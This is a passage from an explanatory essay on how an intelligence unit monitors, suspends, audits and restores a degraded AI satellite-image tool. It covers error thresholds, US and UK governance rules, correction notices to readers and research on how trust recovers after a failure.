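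In June, the CIA's director described a looser approach, promising to "experiment, and course correct as we go" (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). He did not say what would prompt a correction or who would order it. The agency may have classified rules on this, but if it doesn't, correction depends on who notices a fault and how much authority they have.

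### Weighing a false alarm against continued use

In the earlier examples, the site tool was right on 160 of 200 sites and an analyst working alone was right on 140. If haze doubled the tool's rate of wrong flags, the tool would be right on 132. The table gives the expected errors on 200 sites if haze does not affect the analyst, an assumption that favors the analyst.

| | Tool works as tested | Haze has doubled the rate of wrong flags |
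|---|---|---|
| Unit keeps using the tool | 40 | 68 |
| Analysts work alone | 60 | 60 |

Suspending a healthy tool adds 20 errors, while suspending the degraded one prevents only 8. If F is the harm from suspending a healthy tool and A is the harm avoided by suspending a degraded one, suspension is worthwhile when the chance of degradation is above

F / (F + A).

Here the threshold is 20/28, or 71%. It would be lower if the fault were worse, or if the unit had enough time to examine every site thoroughly without the tool. It is much lower for decisive findings, because an error there does far more harm and analysts can spend an hour checking a flag instead of relying on it. The plan therefore restricts the tool to leads before suspending it.

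Whether the probability that an alarm is real reaches 71% depends on how often the rule behind it gives false alarms. Suppose the tool develops a serious fault once every two years on average, or 0.5 times a year. The weekly limit of 16 errors produces about 1.6 false alarms a year, so only about 24% of its alarms would be real. The CUSUM produces about 0.07 a year, so about 88% of its alarms would be real. If serious faults came only once in ten years, the CUSUM's figure would fall to 59%.

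Nobody knows how often the tool will fail, so it makes sense to confirm a CUSUM alarm with 100 extra checks, which take about 25 hours. A healthy tool would make 28 or more errors in those checks about 3% of the time, and a degraded one about 92% of the time. If the chance of a fault was 88% before the extra checks, it is still about 38% when they find fewer than 28 errors, so the unit should keep doing extra checks for a while.

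### What the American rules require

American law requires intelligence agencies to monitor their AI, but the public rules set no limit on errors. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, orders the director to set minimum guidelines for evaluating models. It suggests that these guidelines specify when agencies should retrain or retire a model because of its performance. It also requires guidelines for tracking other systems that these changes would affect. A December 2025 amendment requires the head of each agency to track and evaluate the performance of its AI, whether bought or built in-house.

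ODNI's Directive 505 sets more specific duties. Agencies must test their AI for unexpected changes in performance, though each agency decides how often. They must also audit their tools periodically, respond to inaccurate outputs and tell users how to report problems. Each agency's chief AI officer oversees a tool until it is removed from use. If an expected change to one agency's AI could seriously disrupt another agency's work, the first agency must give at least 30 days' notice through the intelligence community's chief AI officer. For unexpected changes, it must give notice as soon as practicable.

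The directive takes its minimum risk practices from an October 2024 memorandum and framework, which the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded on 5 June. The directive also rests on other legal authorities, so its remaining duties did not automatically lapse. The new memorandum ordered a replacement governance policy within 90 days, by early September, but no version appears to be public. The privacy group EPIC criticised the change in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

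The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An agency that cannot suspend a tool would struggle to meet that requirement. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" to include detecting and recovering from performance degradation, but none of its instructions uses the term.

Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would protect analysts from unannounced updates, but a supplier that discovers a serious fault may also need approval to repair or withdraw the model. Contracts could approve certain emergency fixes in advance and require immediate notice to users.

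Some of the detail may stay secret, because the memorandum provides for a classified annex and for standard testing methods that agencies will publish only "where appropriate". The public can therefore see that agencies must monitor their tools, but not whether a particular tool has passed its tests or what would lead an agency to suspend it.

### NIST's advice, British rules and accreditation

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) advises organisations to decide who is responsible for switching off a system that performs outside its intended use, and to plan how to retire it safely. The site unit's plan is similar. The framework is voluntary, so agencies don't have to follow it unless a contract or internal policy has adopted it.

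In Britain, the Data Protection Act 2018 requires a police force that has sent out incorrect personal data for law enforcement purposes to notify the recipient without delay once the mistake emerges. This would cover a false AI-generated claim about a named suspect, but not normally a wrong label on a factory. The Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, JSP 936 (2024), applies within defence. The intelligence agencies' internal rules for suspending a tool do not appear to be public.

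Hughes and colleagues, writing for CETaS, proposed an accreditation programme in which systems would have to meet common minimum standards before individual organisations approved them for specific problems. This would fill part of the gap, but it remains a recommendation, and no trial has shown that it would reduce errors.

Accreditation would be most useful if each approval had set conditions for lapsing. The site tool's certificate could cover one model version, clear daytime images and an error rate below 26%, the upper end of what the baseline test allows. A new version or a hazy winter would then suspend the approval automatically. A certificate without such conditions might do harm, because people who already trust AI follow it more readily when told it has been extensively tested.

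### Finding the reports that relied on the tool

Suspending a tool prevents new errors but leaves the old ones in circulation. To find them, the unit first needs the date of the last clean check, the last point at which it has good evidence that the tool worked as tested. It can start from where the CUSUM total began to climb, which is around when errors increased. But a single week with an ordinary error count is weak evidence that the tool was working, because a tool degraded by haze would still make 13 or fewer errors in about one weekly check in seven.

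Other records can narrow the date. The image archive will show when haze became common, and a supplier may know when a faulty update went out. If the records conflict, the unit should use the earliest plausible date, because rechecking a few extra reports is better than missing a wrong one.

The unit then lists every report since then that used the tool. This is easy if analysts recorded each use in the working file and nearly impossible otherwise. The list must also include later reports that quoted the affected ones and any partner agency's work that drew on them. If the tool's labels determined where satellites took images, the unit should also look for sites that it stopped watching.

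Suppose the last clean check was four weeks ago and the tool has labelled 800 sites since. A flag was a decisive finding in 25 cases. At the tested reliability, about 9 of those flags would be wrong. If haze doubled the rate of wrong flags for the whole period, 13 or 14 would be wrong, so haze would account for only 4 or 5 of the errors. A second analyst may already have caught some of these errors, but a review limited to those clearly caused by haze would leave many of the others uncorrected.

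Rechecking 25 decisive flags at an hour each takes 25 hours. The order should depend on what readers are about to do, so a site that an aircraft will photograph tomorrow should be rechecked before one in an annual survey. The analyst doing the recheck should use evidence the tool did not have and, where possible, should not know what the original report concluded.

The unit should recalculate any total or trend that used the tool's labels, because striking out flags one at a time won't find every affected judgement. Haze raises the number of flags from 76 to 104 per 200 sites even if nothing has changed on the ground. A report that activity in the region was rising could be wrong for this reason, even though no single flag was decisive.

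### Telling readers that a report was wrong

Some readers need a warning before the recheck is finished. A short first notice can tell them that the unit is re-examining a judgement because of a suspected fault, when to expect the result, and whom to call if they have to act sooner. Sending this for all 25 flags will cast doubt on 11 or 12 that turn out to be right even if the tool had degraded, so it makes sense to send it first to people with a decision pending. The second notice gives the result:

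> On 9 January we judged that the site was likely active. We now judge that it is unlikely to be active. The earlier judgement depended on an AI tool that winter haze had degraded. A second analyst has since found no sign of activity in three clearer images. Please send this notice to anyone who received the January report from you.

The notice gives both the old and new judgements because a reader may remember the conclusion but not the report it came from. It should go to everyone who received the original report, including the private office that shortened it for the minister. If a recheck confirms a judgement, readers who received the first notice need to know that.

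Analysts may hesitate to send such notices, because readers can blame the person who passed on the error. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a simulated adviser. In some cases the adviser missed an invalid course, and the adviser or an AI assistant corrected the mistake before the schedule was final. People still trusted the adviser less after a corrected error, and they did not trust the AI more after seeing it make the correction.

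The result suggests that human advisers are still blamed for an error when they correct it promptly, although that experiment involved choosing courses rather than national security, and the adviser made the mistake, not the AI. A unit that lets each analyst decide whether to send corrections will probably get too few. It would be better for one person to send them all as a routine duty, using the list from the review.

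Intelligence services can retract or revise many old reports at once. On 20 February 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that it was retracting or substantively revising 19 reports after an outside board reviewed hundreds from the previous decade. The case did not involve AI. The agency said the reports fell short of its analytic standards and were not independent of political considerations.

The retractions caused a political dispute. In *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026), Warner said that intelligence professionals should make such judgements and objected to the role of political appointees. A review after a tool failure is less open to the charge of politicization if the unit selects reports by the tool's version and the dates of the fault. Anyone with access to the files can then check that the list is complete,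 whatever they think of the reports' conclusions.

### Working without the tool

Every unit needs a way to work without its tool, because a dispute with the supplier can take away even a tool that never degrades, as Anthropic's clash with the US government showed. In March the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and the White House memorandum now directs agencies to bring in models from several suppliers.

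The immediate problem for the site unit is time, because 200 sites take 50 hours without the tool instead of 18. The extra 32 hours are nearly a full working week for one analyst. If nobody can be spared, the head of the unit should use the 18 hours to examine the 72 most important sites thoroughly and tell readers that nobody has examined the other 128. Hurrying through all 200 would hide from readers how little attention each site had received.

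Analysts also need to remember how to do the work without the tool. In Dorton and Harper's interview study, some specialists could no longer recognise their tool's mistakes. Analysts can stay in practice with little extra effort if they take turns doing the weekly check of 50 outputs and judge each site before seeing the label. The check then also measures how accurate they are without the tool, which the unit needs to know when deciding whether to suspend it.

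A replacement tool may have the same fault. If haze caused the errors, radar images or power records would be a better substitute than another model reading the same photographs. If a supplier's update caused them, the previous version may work well, but another company's product may not, because it could use the same updated model under a different name. The unit should find the cause before choosing a substitute, or at least test the substitute on the cases the first tool got wrong. The test should also include ordinary cases, since a model can do well on the first tool's failures and still be worse overall.

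### How trust changes after a failure

People can keep distrusting a tool long after it has stopped failing. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a simulated AI in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Participants saw a question, the AI's answer and its confidence, then bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right and immediately learned the result. One group saw 60 answers with sensible confidence figures. Another saw ten such answers, then five wrong answers with confidence of 70% to 100%, then another 45 with sensible figures.

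The first group bet 7 cents on average and judged correctly 89% of the time whether the AI was right. After the five confident errors, the second group bet 5 cents and judged correctly 78% of the time. It earned about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 for the first group. Right answers given with low confidence reduced people's bets less than the confident errors did.

In a follow-up that varied the number of confident errors, a single error had no clear effect on bets. After five, people recovered some of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and late in the session they could do so 90% of the time, but their bets did not recover and were still only 5.3 cents. Distrust also spread between subjects. When the errors came only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on the affected subject and 0.5 cents on the other. Similarly, an analyst who catches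 a language model inventing a source may stop using it for translation, which it might still do well.

Some of this caution was reasonable. Nobody told the participants that a fault had occurred or been repaired, so they could not know whether the errors would return. The experiment therefore shows how slowly trust recovers when good performance is the only evidence of a repair. Dhuliawala and colleagues did not test ways to restore trust. The sessions also lasted under seven minutes on average, and the questions were fictional.

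Later research on repairing trust has mostly used robots. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), trust in a robot that delivered materials fell from 76.5 to 57.0 after a failure. An apology with a sad face raised it to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. In a second task, the apology recovered 38%. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites an experiment with repeated failures in which apologies, denials, promises and explanations never fully restored trust.

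Trust regained through a robot's apology may be undeserved, because apologizing doesn't make the robot more reliable. Findings on explanations and promises are more useful to an analyst's unit. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes earlier research in which detailed explanations restored trust better than general acknowledgements, and a robot that broke a promise to improve lost more trust than one that had made no promise. A unit should therefore explain exactly what went wrong and avoid promising that it won't happen again.

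### Does a warning change how much people trust a tool?

An on-screen warning would be a much less drastic response than suspension. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot system that kept two scores between 0 and 1, one for how much the user trusted the chatbot and one for how trustworthy the chatbot was. When the gap between them grew too large, the system displayed a warning and could trigger a further response.

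Fifteen users worked with a chatbot that ran on a real language model, while hidden researchers inserted errors into its work on hiring, financial and legal tasks. The researchers also decided how much each error or correction should change the machine's score. The user's score depended mainly on whether the user accepted each answer, and less on the user's own ratings.

In 16 of the 25 recorded cases where the chatbot's score fell, the user's trust score did not change, although both scores were on the screen. When users trusted the chatbot too much, their trust score did not change after 21 of 26 warnings to verify the output carefully.

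Other responses seemed to do more. When users trusted the chatbot too much, correcting its answer narrowed the gap in all 6 cases, while adding an explanation narrowed it in only 1 of 4. With so few cases, the Wilson intervals are wide, running from 61% to 100% for corrections and from 5% to 70% for explanations. Even these are too narrow, because several cases could come from the same person.

The scoring also favoured corrections, because a correction automatically raised the machine's score and a supplementary explanation did not. In 3 of the 6 cases the user's trust rose too, so the gap between trust and score closed because the score rose by more, not because the user became more careful. Ding and colleagues also chose when to intervene instead of deciding at random, so they make no claim about what caused the changes. Their results give little support to relying on a warning alone but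 can't show that a correction works better than an explanation.

These users seemed to react too little to errors and the people in the betting game too much, probably because the game revealed each error immediately and took the player's money. The chatbot's users had to notice the faults themselves, with only a changing number to help them. A unit that wants analysts to take a fault seriously should therefore show them several of the tool's actual mistakes along with the overall error rate.

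### Conditions for bringing the tool back

The first condition for restoring a tool is that the unit knows why it failed. If the error rate drops again without an explanation, the cause may return, so the unit should restore the tool only for generating leads. Some causes can't be fixed. The unit can't remove winter haze, for example, but it could let the tool label clear images and send hazy ones to analysts.

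The unit then repeats the baseline test on new cases, including many of the kind that went wrong. If the repair involved a new model, the unit also has to work out new corrections to the model's confidence figures.

The tool then labels current sites in parallel with the analysts, who work without seeing its labels. At 50 checks a week, four weeks give 200 comparisons. The unit could agree beforehand to restore the tool if it makes 50 errors or fewer. A tool that works as originally tested would pass about 97% of the time, and one with the haze fault less than 1% of the time. But a tool whose error rate had risen to 26% would still pass about 40% of the time, so the weekly checks have to continue after the tool returns, with the CUSUM total reset to zero.

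Finally, analysts need to know what changed. An email announcing that "the issue has been resolved" would leave them in the same position as the players in the betting game, who could only watch and guess. A more useful message would be:

> From mid-December, haze roughly doubled the share of inactive sites that the tool wrongly flagged. The tool now labels clear images only, and hazy ones go to an analyst. In four weeks of parallel use it was wrong on 41 of 200 clear images, about the same rate as in the original test. About three in ten flags marked 90% are still wrong. Anyone who sees a flag on a hazy image should report it to the team leader the same day.
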